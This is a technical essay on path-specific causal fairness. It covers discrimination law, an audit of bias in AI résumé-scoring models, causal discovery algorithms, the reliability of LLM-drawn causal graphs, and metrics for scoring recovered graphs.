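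Experts don't always agree on the labels. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, asked two domain experts to draw a graph for lending decisions and mark each arrow as admissible or not. The experts' agreement was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are admissible, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that lenders publish a graph and its labels in advance, so that nobody can relabel a path after seeing the results. This safeguard is sensible, but it doesn't make the graph correct. In their simulation of direct discrimination, the measured share of decisions that changed with gender along forbidden paths was 43%. When they left the direct arrow out of the graph, the measured share fell to 1.2%, although the discrimination was the same.

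### Paths that contain both kinds of variable

Many paths run through both a proxy and a job-relevant variable, so the rules conflict. One way to settle the conflict is to count such a path as explained. This follows from Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of unresolved discrimination, under which a path is acceptable if it passes through a resolving variable, whatever else it passes through.

This can make a path that begins in discrimination count as fair. Suppose the company in the earlier hiring example stops using managers' ratings and scores applicants only on their years in a senior post, at five points a year. Managers still rate men more highly for the same work, and those ratings determine who gets senior posts, so women have one year less senior experience on average. The path is now sex → rating → senior experience → score. Senior experience is relevant to the job, so the whole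 path counts as explained and the analysis finds no unfair effect, even though the biased ratings still lower women's scores by five points on average.

Chiappa and Gillam avoid this by labeling individual arrows as unfair. In their Adult analysis, the arrow from sex to marital status is unfair, so every path that starts with it is unfair too, even one that later runs through education. They accept the effect that starts with the direct arrow from sex to education. Under their approach, the company's arrow from sex to rating would be unfair, and all five points would count as unfair.

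The arrow approach seems better to me than excusing every mixed path, but 

it requires the analyst to know the whole chain. If nobody recorded the ratings, the graph would show only sex → senior experience → score, with nothing to mark as unfair. The approach also has no natural stopping point. An analyst who traces women's education or working hours far enough back will probably find some unfair treatment behind each of them. Every path then becomes unfair, and path-specific fairness turns into counterfactual fairness.

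### Paths in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* associates disparate treatment with direct effects and disparate impact with indirect ones. The paper treats business necessity, the employer's main defence, as a list of effects that a decision-maker may keep.

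*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* uses a list of allowed effects, which can include any combination of direct, indirect and spurious effects, or none, giving eight possible lists. An effect on the list must be the same size in the model's predictions as in the real outcomes, and any other effect must be zero in the predictions. An empty list leads to demographic parity, while a full list leads to predictive parity, under which people with the same prediction have the same average outcome whatever their group. The paper leaves the choice of list to social consensus and the law.

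The legal and causal categories match most closely for disparate treatment, because the legal test that Pearl cited, which changes only the employee's race, concerns a direct effect. But conduct that counts as disparate treatment in law can appear in the graph as an indirect path. An employer who rejects people from certain postcodes to avoid Black applicants commits disparate treatment, although the path from race to rejection runs through postcode. Rejecting pregnant applicants is also disparate treatment, because American law has treated pregnancy as part of sex since 1978, although pregnancy would be a mediator in the graph.

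In a disparate-impact case, a worker must show that a specific policy causes a significant disparity. The employer can reply that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the worker can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative exists. A common initial check is the four-fifths rule, which flags a practice if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Berkeley's ratio was 78%, so the rule would have flagged its admissions if they had been hiring decisions.

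Path analysis can help show how a disparity arises, but it divides effects among variables such as education, while a legal claim is about a practice, such as requiring a degree. Education may be relevant to a job even if the degree requirement isn't justified. A worker who argues that a better alternative exists has to compare the employer's rule with another rule, and the size of an effect along a path doesn't provide that comparison.

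The bonuses for women in the hiring example each satisfied a fairness criterion, but a company that used them could break the law even if its corrected scores satisfied path-specific fairness. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests by race or sex.

Federal policy has turned against disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give its enforcement low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. As Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reported, the opinion would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It proposes three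 changes:

- An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- A worker must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors or other practices.
- A worker must identify an alternative that is less problematic and serves the employer's purpose equally well.

Path analysis suits the requirement to prove causation because it can separate the effect of an employer's test from differences that existed before anyone applied. The change to business necessity matters more for labelling paths as fair or unfair, because it reverses the default. Under the opinion, background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related, so a path through any of them would count as fair unless the worker could show that the practice was irrational or arbitrary. An analyst could therefore compute the same effects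 from the same graph and judge them unfair before the opinion but fair after it.

Other agencies have made similar changes. The Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of disparate impact in August 2026 (Appel 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). It said such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*) and has revoked its guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*).

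Data for path-specific fairness analyses may become scarcer. The EEOC voted on 21 July 2026 to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers report their workers' sex and race by type of job. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged readers to object before public comments closed on 24 August.

None of these steps repeals Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't bind the courts, and workers can still sue. But the courts may change the rules. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case about disparate-impact liability is on its way to the Supreme Court.

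### Paths in EU law

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the equal treatment directives, a neutral-looking rule discriminates indirectly if it puts people of one sex, for example, at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Nobody has to prove intent. A path through a job-relevant variable isn't automatically fair, because the employer must also show that the rule was necessary, not just convenient or helpful.

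Employers can rarely justify direct discrimination by sex or race, but the EU's employment directive of 2000 allows member states to permit direct differences of treatment by age if they are a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. A minimum age for some jobs might qualify. So the rule that the direct path is always unfair does not hold for age under EU law.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) compares EU non-discrimination law with statistical measures of fairness. It uses the Berkeley admissions case to demonstrate conditional demographic parity, which compares selection rates among people who share some characteristic. This measure doesn't require a causal graph, but someone still has to decide that conditioning on department is acceptable, which is the same judgement as labelling the department path fair.

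An analyst in the EU also needs permission to use the data. The General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data on racial or ethnic origin, but not to data on sex or age, so an audit for racial bias faces stricter rules. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception in Article 10(5) for providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. They may process specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would be inadequate. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Providers can use the exception to measure a path, but it gives no test for whether the path is fair.

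### PopResume

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used the American legal distinction to audit AI models that score résumés. They treat education and years of experience as qualifications, which business necessity may justify, and name and address as proxies. They call the path through the proxies "redlining", after the practice of refusing services to certain neighbourhoods.

They built 60,884 résumés for five occupations: 17,632 for nurses, 16,188 for schoolteachers, 13,370 for software developers, 7,784 for accountants and 5,910 for construction labourers. Each applicant's gender, race, age, state and education came from a real person in a 2023 US census survey. Years of experience came from a model fitted to a long-running household survey, first names from Social Security records and surnames from the 2010 census. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with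 fictional schools and employers.

The construction rests on several assumptions:

- Employed people aged 18 to 44 resemble the people who apply for these jobs.
- First names depend only on gender and age, and surnames only on race.
- The different surveys and records are consistent with one another.
- Among people with the same other characteristics, experience follows a bell curve cut off at zero and at the number of years since age 18.

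The assumption about names probably weakens the signal of race, because only the surname indicates race in these résumés. Real first names can also be racially distinctive, and the correspondence experiments relied on this. The audit treats the whole effect of experience as potentially justified, even though experience reflects real work histories, including career breaks and any past discrimination in hiring.

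Qualifications and proxies can interact, so Yu and colleagues average each one's effect over the two orders in which they can be changed. Suppose a résumé with a woman's typical name and qualifications scores 60. It scores 64 with only the qualifications changed to a man's, 62 with only the name changed, and 70 with both changed. Changing the qualifications adds 4 points if done first and 8 if done second, for an average of 6. Changing the name adds 2 or 6, for an average of 4, and the two averages sum to the full 10 points. If address affects experience, the path through both counts as a proxy path, so this method doesn't treat mixed paths as fair.

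Four language models scored the résumés as text: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Four vision-language models scored them as pictures, with and without a synthetic photo of the applicant: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. These models date from 2023 to 2025, so current hiring tools may behave differently. Scores ran from 0 to 100. Five occupations, three formats, two attributes (gender and race) and four models per format made 120 cases.

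Yu and colleagues identify five patterns, which can overlap. In the examples below, positive numbers favour men in the gender cases and white applicants in the race case:

| Pattern | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé doesn't state gender or race | 49 of 80 | Gemini, accountants, gender: +5.25 direct |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel | 6 of 120 | GPT-4o-mini, software developers, gender: −0.88 direct, +0.85 indirect |
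| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 | Llama, teachers, gender: +0.83 |
| Effect through name and address only | 6 of 120 | Gemini, software developers, race: −0.75 |
| Effects through both | 53 of 120 | Llama, software developers, gender: +2.76 through qualifications, −1.46 through name and address |

An effect counted as present if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero and as negligible otherwise. If there were no direct effects, about four of the 80 cases would still show one by chance, so chance can't explain a count of 49. The "only" patterns are less certain because an interval that includes zero may also include a sizeable effect.

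The 49 cases are still weak evidence of direct discrimination. A model can infer an applicant's gender only from the text of the résumé. If the name, address, qualifications and age are the same, the résumés of a man and a woman differ only in random details, so the true direct effect should be zero. Yu and colleagues attribute their result to models inferring gender or race from details such as names and education, but in their graph an effect that runs through a name belongs to the proxy path.

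A likelier explanation is that the researchers had to simplify the variables to get stable estimates. They grouped first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, states into four regions, and seven levels of education into three. A woman with a master's degree and a man with a doctorate count as equally educated, so any difference in their scores can appear as a direct effect of gender. Some of the apparent direct effect may therefore come from education, which the audit treats as a legitimate path.

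Gender and first name are also so closely linked that their effects are hard to separate. When Mistral scored construction labourers, the estimated direct effect was −2.43 and the effect through name and address was +2.43. For the accountants scored by Gemini, the +5.25 came with −6.21 through name and address, and the total effect was only 1.08. The estimated effects of two nearly identical variables often err in opposite directions, so some of the cancellations in the table may come from estimation error rather than from the models.

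Photos provide firmer evidence, because they give a model information about gender and race that isn't in the name, address or qualifications. Of the 40 combinations of vision-language model, occupation and attribute, 21 showed a direct effect without photos and 31 with them. The largest change was in InternVL2's scores for construction labourers, where men's direct advantage rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points. However, the image generator may have varied hairstyles, glasses or other features along with gender and race.

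Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their division of variables is one plausible choice, and that it might differ in other countries or industries. They have not yet tested whether the method recovers a bias of known size deliberately built into a model along a known path.

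## Learning the causal graph from data

Every effect computed so far depended on a graph that somebody had drawn. The fourth premise of the argument requires a graph learned by an algorithm to have the right paths. Most causal discovery algorithms use the associations and independencies among variables to infer a graph.

Suppose that education and income are associated in the whole population but independent among people with the same occupation. Of the four ways to link the three variables through occupation, three fit this pattern:

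| Graph | Education and income overall | Within one occupation |
|---|---|---|
| education → occupation → income | Associated | Independent |
| income → occupation → education | Associated | Independent |
| education ← occupation → income | Associated | Independent |
| education → occupation ← income | Independent | Associated |

The three graphs with the same pattern form an equivalence class. More records would allow more precise estimates of the associations but would not distinguish the graphs, because all three predict the same associations. The problem arises even with two variables. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that a model in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X can fit the same data equally well. An algorithm that relies on independence therefore returns a partially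 directed graph, here education — occupation — income with no arrowheads.

In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) simulated 100,000 records from a graph with six variables and seven directed edges. Three standard algorithms found all seven edges, directed four of them correctly and left three undirected. No amount of data would have shown which way those three point, because a graph with some of those edges reversed can produce exactly the same distribution if its weights and noise are adjusted.

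### One reversed arrow

An undirected edge matters for fairness because the same variable can be a mediator or a confounder, depending on which way the edge points. The following example uses the rates from the first version of the degree example, with equal numbers of men and women. A is the attribute, and C is a yes-or-no variable that no longer has to be a degree. 60% of men and 40% of women have C. The high-income rate is 0.5 for men with C and 0.2 for men without it, and 0.4 for women with C and 0.1 for women without it.

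| | If A → C | If C → A |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.38 − 0.22 = 0.16 | 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.4) + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.10 |
| Direct effect | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Indirect effect | 0.06 | 0 |
| Spurious part of the gap | 0 | 0.06 |

If A causes C, the analyst compares the two groups without adjusting for C, but if C causes A, the analyst has to compare people with the same value of C and then average over the population, half of whom have C. Someone who objects to the path through C would find an unfair effect of 0.06 if A causes C and none if C causes A. Both graphs fit the data perfectly because each joins every pair of variables and so implies no independence.

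An arrow between sex and having a degree only makes sense if it runs from sex to the degree. The Adult dataset also records race and country of birth, and it is much less clear which way an arrow between those two should point, or whether there should be one.

### How the algorithms work

PC, which takes its name from its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works by elimination:

1. Join every pair of variables with an edge.
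2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent. Then remove it if they are independent among people with the same value of one neighbouring variable, then of two, and so on.
3. Look at each pair of unjoined variables with a common neighbour. If they became independent without holding that neighbour fixed, the neighbour is a collider, so point both edges into it.
4. Direct any remaining edge whose opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider.

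PC assumes that no hidden variable causes two of the measured ones. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph requires it, not because effects happen to cancel. The hypothetical company in *Causal Fairness Analysis* violates faithfulness because women's better performance exactly offsets an executive's bias, leaving gender independent of salary. PC would remove the edge between gender and salary in step 2. In step 3 it would mistake performance for a collider and return gender → performance ← salary. This graph omits the direct discrimination and reverses the arrow between performance and salary.

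Exact cancellation must be rare, but the Adult file violates faithfulness in another way, by recording education twice, as a category and as a number. Among people in the same category, the number never varies, so it is independent of income. Likewise, the category is independent of income among people with the same number. Unless the analyst dropped one of the two columns first, PC would remove the edges between both columns and income, leaving a graph with no direct link from education to income.

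The independence tests are also a weak point. The usual test for numerical data assumes bell-shaped distributions, and the usual test for categories requires the analyst to divide age and hours into bands. Holding many categorical variables fixed at once also leaves few people in each group. Adult has 16 levels of education, 14 occupations and seven kinds of marital status, which make 1,568 combinations with an average of 31 records each. The test could miss a weak direct effect of sex on income in groups that small, and PC would then leave out the arrow between them.

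GES (greedy equivalence search) scores whole graphs instead. It starts with no edges, adds whichever edge most improves the score until none does, and then removes edges in the same way. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of records:

Score = log-likelihood − (k/2) × ln n

GES scores a graph by its log-likelihood, which measures how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity. With Adult's 48,842 records, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 5.4. If education is already a cause of income, the model has 16 income rates, one per education level. Adding sex as a cause doubles them to 32, so the arrow from sex has to raise the log-likelihood by about 86. GES may therefore leave out an effect that is real but small. It also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and because equivalent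 graphs get the same score, it leaves the same kinds of edges undirected as PC does.

FCI (fast causal inference) extends PC to allow for hidden common causes. It runs additional tests, and its graphs have more kinds of edge. A double-headed arrow between education and income would mean something unmeasured, such as family wealth, affects both. A circle at the end of an edge means the data don't determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. FCI still needs faithfulness and reliable tests, and because it assumes less than PC, it usually determines the direction of fewer edges.

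FCI can also allow for selection, which PC and GES assume is absent. When Binkytė and colleagues ran all three algorithms on seven Adult variables, each returned an undirected edge between sex and age. Neither can cause the other, so the edge more likely appears because the file includes only people with paid work, and men and women tend to work at different ages. PC and GES cannot represent selection, so anyone who wants a fully directed graph from them must choose a direction for this edge, even though neither is possible.

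LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can direct edges that independence tests leave undirected. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, that the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, and that there are no hidden common causes. For example, suppose the cause is the roll of one die and the effect is the total after rolling a second. If we predict the total from the first roll, our error depends only on the second die, so it varies equally whatever the first die showed. If we predict the first roll from the total, our error depends on the total. A total of 12 means the first die showed a six, but a total of 7 is possible with any first roll. LiNGAM chooses the direction in which the error is independent of the predictor. If the noise is bell-shaped, the error is independent of the predictor in both directions, so LiNGAM can't identify which variable is the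 cause.

In the simulation by Binkytė and colleagues, LiNGAM produced the wrong graph when the noise was bell-shaped and the correct one when it was uniform. They didn't run LiNGAM on the Adult data, which mix numbers with categories. LiNGAM assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus continuous noise, and a yes-or-no income label can't take that form.

NOTEARS turns the search into a single optimisation problem. It gives every possible arrow a weight, collects the weights in a table W, and minimises prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. To rule out cycles, it requires that

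h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

where d is the number of variables, W ∘ W is the table with each weight squared, and tr adds up the diagonal. In effect, h adds up the weights around every possible loop, so it is zero only if there are no loops. A later method, DAGMA, uses a different formula for the same purpose. Both assume that there are no hidden common causes, and their standard versions assume linear effects.

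NOTEARS then deletes arrows with small weights. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) used a cut-off of 0.3. In the worked example at the start, sex had a direct effect of $3,000 on income. The weight of that effect is 3 if income is measured in thousands of dollars but 0.03 if measured in hundreds of thousands, so a change of units could delete the arrow. Rescaling every variable to the same spread avoids this, but a small effect can still fall below the cut-off.

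A path missing from a learned graph is hard to interpret. *Causal Humility* (2026) distinguishes paths that are visible in the graph, absent from it, or unresolved because an edge has no clear direction. It adds that an absent path isn't evidence that the social mechanism doesn't exist.

### Time order

Analysts can settle the direction of many edges with facts that aren't in the data. Causes come before their effects, and a person's sex, race and date of birth come before schooling, which mostly comes before earnings. Binkytė and colleagues put the variables in the Adult dataset in three tiers: age and sex, then education and marital status, then class of employer, working hours and income. A variable can affect only variables in its own tier or a later one.

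In the reversed-arrow example, this is enough to establish that sex affects having a degree, so the total effect is 0.16. One fact can also determine the direction of several edges. In the six-variable simulation, knowing that the first variable came before the second would have directed the edge between them. That would then have directed another edge, because the opposite direction would have created a new collider.

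Without such constraints, an algorithm can return absurd arrows. In *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (2024), Maasch, Gan and colleagues ran PC on the records of American liver transplant candidates and got arrows from weight to sex, height to sex and blood type to age.

In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran GES on the Adult dataset and got an undirected edge between gender and occupation. They consider both directions plausible, because occupations can shape how society perceives gender. But Adult records each person's sex, not society's perception of it, and sex precedes occupation, so the edge should run from sex to occupation.

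The researchers then generated new data from two graphs that direct this edge in opposite ways, and trained models on each set. With one graph, leaving out hours and marital status raised the gap in true positive rates between men and women by 0.15. With the other, leaving out features reduced the gap in every case. Equivalent graphs can reproduce the same data, so the difference probably comes from the linear equations fitted to each graph. Uncertainty about an edge's direction can therefore affect even conclusions that don't involve path-specific effects.

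The time-ordered tiers leave open the edge between sex and age, which are both in the first tier, and they don't rule out an effect of income on hours. They are also only roughly accurate, because some people go back to school after years of work.

A more serious problem is that the tiers can determine part of the result in advance. If sex is in the first tier, any edge between sex and a later variable must point away from sex, and the data are used only to test whether the edge exists. The association between sex and marriage in Adult may come mostly from whom the survey included, as we saw earlier, but PC with tiers would still return sex → marital status. An analyst who treats marital status as a proxy would then count the path through it as unfair, even though the direction of the arrow was assumed rather than learned from the data.

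### Searching only around the outcome

An analyst who wants to know only whether sex affects income directly doesn't need the whole graph. LD3 (local discovery for direct discrimination), which Maasch and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, looks only for the direct causes of the outcome. With sex as the attribute and income as the outcome, it works like this:

1. Discard every variable that is unrelated to both sex and income, or that is unrelated to income among people of the same sex.
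2. Set aside every variable that is unrelated to sex overall but related to it among people with the same income. These are other causes of income, made visible by the collider effect.
3. From the rest, keep each variable that is still related to income when sex and all the other remaining variables are held fixed, including those set aside.
4. Test whether sex and income are independent when the kept variables are held fixed. If they aren't, report a direct arrow.

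The number of tests LD3 runs grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas in PC it can grow exponentially. Maasch and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, LD3 gives the right answer if faithfulness and the usual assumptions about causal graphs hold, the outcome affects none of the measured variables, and the data include all of the outcome's direct causes. This result still holds if other variables in the graph are hidden.

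The condition on direct causes is hard to meet with the Adult dataset, which doesn't record field of study or years of experience. If men and women study different subjects that lead to different pay, LD3 will report a direct arrow from sex to income even if every employer pays men and women equally for the same work.

LD3 measures the direct effect by comparing men and women at each combination of the other direct causes, then averaging the differences, weighted by how common each combination is in the population. In the second version of the degree example, this gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, close to the natural direct effect of 0.14. Maasch and colleagues advise caution when the average is zero, because opposite effects can cancel out.

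LD3 avoids the reversed-arrow problem, because the direct effect in that example is 0.10 whichever way the arrow between A and C points. But LD3 doesn't distinguish confounders from mediators, so it can't be used to separate indirect effects from spurious ones or to assess the paths through education or occupation.

### Letting a language model decide the arrows

Language models offer another source of direction, since they have read a great deal about what sex, education and income have to do with one another. In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Khadija Zanna and Akane Sano combine a model's answers with statistics from the data. They build on a breadth-first search, in which the model first names the variables that nothing else causes and then says what each variable affects. Their addition is a score for deciding which pairs of variables to ask about:

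Score(x, y) = w₁ × (mutual information + partial correlation) / 2 + w₂ × 1 / (1 + e^(−confidence)) + w₃ × 1.5 / (1 + earlier queries)

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Partial correlation measures the linear association that remains after accounting for other variables. Confidence, from 0 to 1, is the average probability that the model assigned to its previous answer about the pair, and the last term favours pairs that the method has asked about less often. The three weights are adjustable. Each round has three steps:

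1. Pick the pair with the highest score among those not yet asked about.
2. Ask the model whether x causally affects y, yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes and the arrow wouldn't complete a cycle, add it. Otherwise discard it.

The rounds end when the method reaches a limit on queries or the scores fall below a threshold.

The data thus determine which pairs of variables the model is asked about, but the model's answer alone determines whether the graph has an arrow between them, however strong or weak their association in the data. Suppose one company pays men and women equally and another doesn't, but their personnel files have the same column names. If the model answers yes because women generally earn less, the graph will show an arrow from sex to pay for both companies.

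The two statistics also don't indicate an arrow's direction, because each has the same value for (sex, education) as for (education, sex). If the model would accept an arrow in either direction, the cycle check blocks whichever comes second.

The confidence and history terms seem to have little effect. Pairs that the method has never queried all have a query count of zero and no previous answer, so only the statistics can rank them. Even when a pair has an earlier answer, raising confidence from 0 to 1 raises the confidence term only from 0.5 to 0.73. The published formula also uses the sign of the partial correlation, so recoding sex from 1 for women to 1 for men could change when the method queries pairs that include sex.

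The limit on queries probably matters more. In the Adult experiments, Zanna and Sano set it between 40 and 100 rounds. The 15 variables form 210 ordered pairs, so with one query per round, at least 110 pairs would not be queried at this stage. An arrow can then be missing just because its pair was never queried. This fits Zanna and Sano's finding that the limit on rounds affected accuracy more than any other setting.

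### Mistakes in the models' arrows

A path-specific analysis must distinguish direct effects from indirect ones, and language models are poor at this. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) put about 2.5 million questions to 12 open-weight models about pairs of variables from six published graphs. The models' answers indicated a direct arrow for 40.0% of pairs where the effect was only indirect, 36.0% of pairs where the arrow ran the other way, and 28.2% of other pairs without an arrow. In a fairness analysis, mistaking an indirect effect for a direct one would make sex → education → income look like direct discrimination.

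The models' stated confidence was also at least 80% for about four-fifths of their mistakes about indirect effects. Confidence calculated from the models' internal probabilities, the kind that Zanna and Sano use, was often close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. Agreement between differently worded prompts was more useful. For the larger models, keeping only arrows supported by at least four of five prompts raised the share of correct arrows from 25% to 33%.

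Some of these mistakes may come from the published graphs, which can omit real arrows. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

Nagesh and colleagues studied how such mistakes affect a single path. In an expert-drawn graph of Alzheimer's disease, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, draw the graph from the variables' names and descriptions, running each of three methods five times. They then estimated the effect of sex from data simulated with the expert graph. The conclusion was wrong in 12 of the 15 runs.

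The model's mistakes depended on how it was prompted. When it judged one pair of variables at a time, it added a direct arrow from sex to the test score in four of five runs. When it drew whole graphs and then merged and edited them, it left sex with no arrows in four of five runs. Its first drafts had all included some effect of sex, but in three runs it deleted those arrows after being told to remove weakly justified ones. This second method produced the most accurate graphs overall, so a graph can be mostly accurate and still omit the path from sex to the outcome that a fairness analysis needs to test.

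Stereotypes are another possible source of false arrows. *BiasCause* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models from 2024 on questions such as who is more likely to be the main caregiver for elderly parents, and had them draw the causal graph behind each answer. On questions where the right response was to avoid naming a group, the best model was right only 13.8% of the time, and nearly all the wrong answers came with what the researchers call a biased graph.

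That figure doesn't measure how often the arrows were false. Xie and colleagues call a graph "biased" if it has a path from a sensitive attribute to an outcome that ought to be fair, and "mistaken" if it has an arrow that isn't true. A path from gender to caregiving may describe society accurately, and a fairness analysis would need to include it. The mistaken graphs are more worrying. For example, when the models recommended jobs based on a first name, some of their graphs showed the name causing the person's gender.

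Training a model to avoid stereotypes could produce the opposite error. The models in *BiasCause* sometimes avoided biased answers by leaving the sensitive attribute out of their reasoning. A model that did this while drawing a graph for a fairness audit would omit the paths that the audit is meant to test. Nagesh and colleagues don't show whether this is why their model dropped the arrows from sex.

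### Memorised graphs

High scores on standard causal graphs can overstate a language model's causal knowledge, because the answers may have been in its training data. Srivastava and colleagues gave models such as GPT-4 the name of a well-known benchmark and asked them to list its variables. The answers were perfect for the graphs called Cancer, Child and Alarm, which is hard to explain by reasoning, but scored zero for four graphs from recent scientific papers.

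Accuracy fell on the newer graphs too. The researchers measured it with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. The breadth-first method scored 0.93 on Asia, a small medical graph from 1988, but 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. The experts who drew the Alzheimer's graph disagreed considerably, so it may also be harder to predict.

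Language models memorise some benchmark graphs better than others. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano could reproduce the Asia graph almost perfectly but showed little or no memory of four other graphs. *DMCD* (2026), which tests a method that combines a language model's proposals with statistics, found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its results.

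Srivastava and colleagues recommend relying more on the data. When they used a model's graph as the starting assumption for the PC algorithm, F1 on the Alzheimer's graph rose from 0.54 to 0.67.

Language models have memorised several datasets, including Adult. When tested in *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), GPT-4 continued the Adult file with real records from it. No true graph of the Adult variables exists, but many fairness papers have drawn one, usually with arrows from sex to education and income. Zanna and Sano based their artificial Adult graph on that literature. If a language model recovers their graph, it may only be repeating what fairness researchers have assumed.

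## Testing recovered graphs against a known graph

The true causal graph for the real Adult records is unknown, so researchers test algorithms on artificial records. They invent a graph, generate records from it, and compare the graph an algorithm recovers with the original. Most scores for this comparison give every arrow the same weight, whether or not it lies on a path from sex to income.

### Scoring the arrows

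Precision is the share of recovered arrows that are in the true graph. Recall is the share of true arrows that the algorithm recovered. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An algorithm can have high precision but low recall, or the reverse. In one test in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, the known graph of nerve pain had 770 arrows. Zanna and Sano's method returned 84, of which about 58 were correct, so its precision was 0.69 and its recall 0.075. Its F1 was 0.136, because F1 stays close to the lower of the two.

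Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of pairs of variables that the recovered graph and the known graph connect differently. A missing arrow, an extra arrow and a reversed arrow each add one.

To score a recovered graph, Nagesh and colleagues count each undirected edge as two opposite arrows, at most one of which can be right. An algorithm that leaves a true edge undirected therefore loses some precision but no recall.

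### Scoring the effects

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed counting wrong effects instead of wrong arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, an analyst computes the total effect of the first on the second, adjusting for the first variable's direct causes in the recovered graph. SID is the number of pairs for which this adjustment can give the wrong effect under the true graph. With p variables, it ranges from 0 to p(p − 1).

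In an example with five variables, X₁ affects X₂, and both affect the other three. One recovered graph adds an unnecessary arrow between two of those three, and another reverses the arrow between X₁ and X₂. Both have an SHD of 1. The extra arrow doesn't make any computed effect wrong, because adjusting for one more variable does no harm here, so the SID is 0. With the reversed arrow, the analyst adjusts for X₂ when computing the effects of X₁ and fails to adjust for X₁ when computing the effects of X₂. All eight of those effects can be wrong, so the SID is 8.

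Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024) generalised this idea in *Adjustment Identification Distance*. To identify the effect of one variable on another, one version of their distance adjusts for everything upstream of the first variable. If the recovered graph has no directed path from the first to the second, it takes the effect to be zero. This distance is zero whenever the recovered graph puts the variables in the right causal order. An auditor can restrict it to chosen pairs, such as sex and income. It also works for partially directed graphs. If the recovered graph leaves an effect undetermined, the distance counts that as correct only when the true graph also leaves it undetermined.

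For fully directed graphs, all these distances are zero if the recovered graph contains every true arrow, no matter how many extra arrows it has. That is fine for someone estimating total effects with plenty of data. It is more of a concern for a fairness auditor, because an extra arrow could run directly from age to income.

### A high score without the direct path

Suppose the true graph has five arrows: sex → education, education → income, sex → income, age → hours, and hours → income. One recovered graph omits only sex → income, and another omits both age → hours and hours → income.

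| | Omits sex → income | Omits both hours arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| SHD | 1 | 2 |
| SID | 1 | 3 |
| Adjustment distance, ancestor version | 0 | 3 |
| Paths from sex to income recovered | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The two graphs tie on precision, and the first scores better on every other graph measure. But an auditor using the first graph would find no direct discrimination, whereas the second graph contains both paths from sex.

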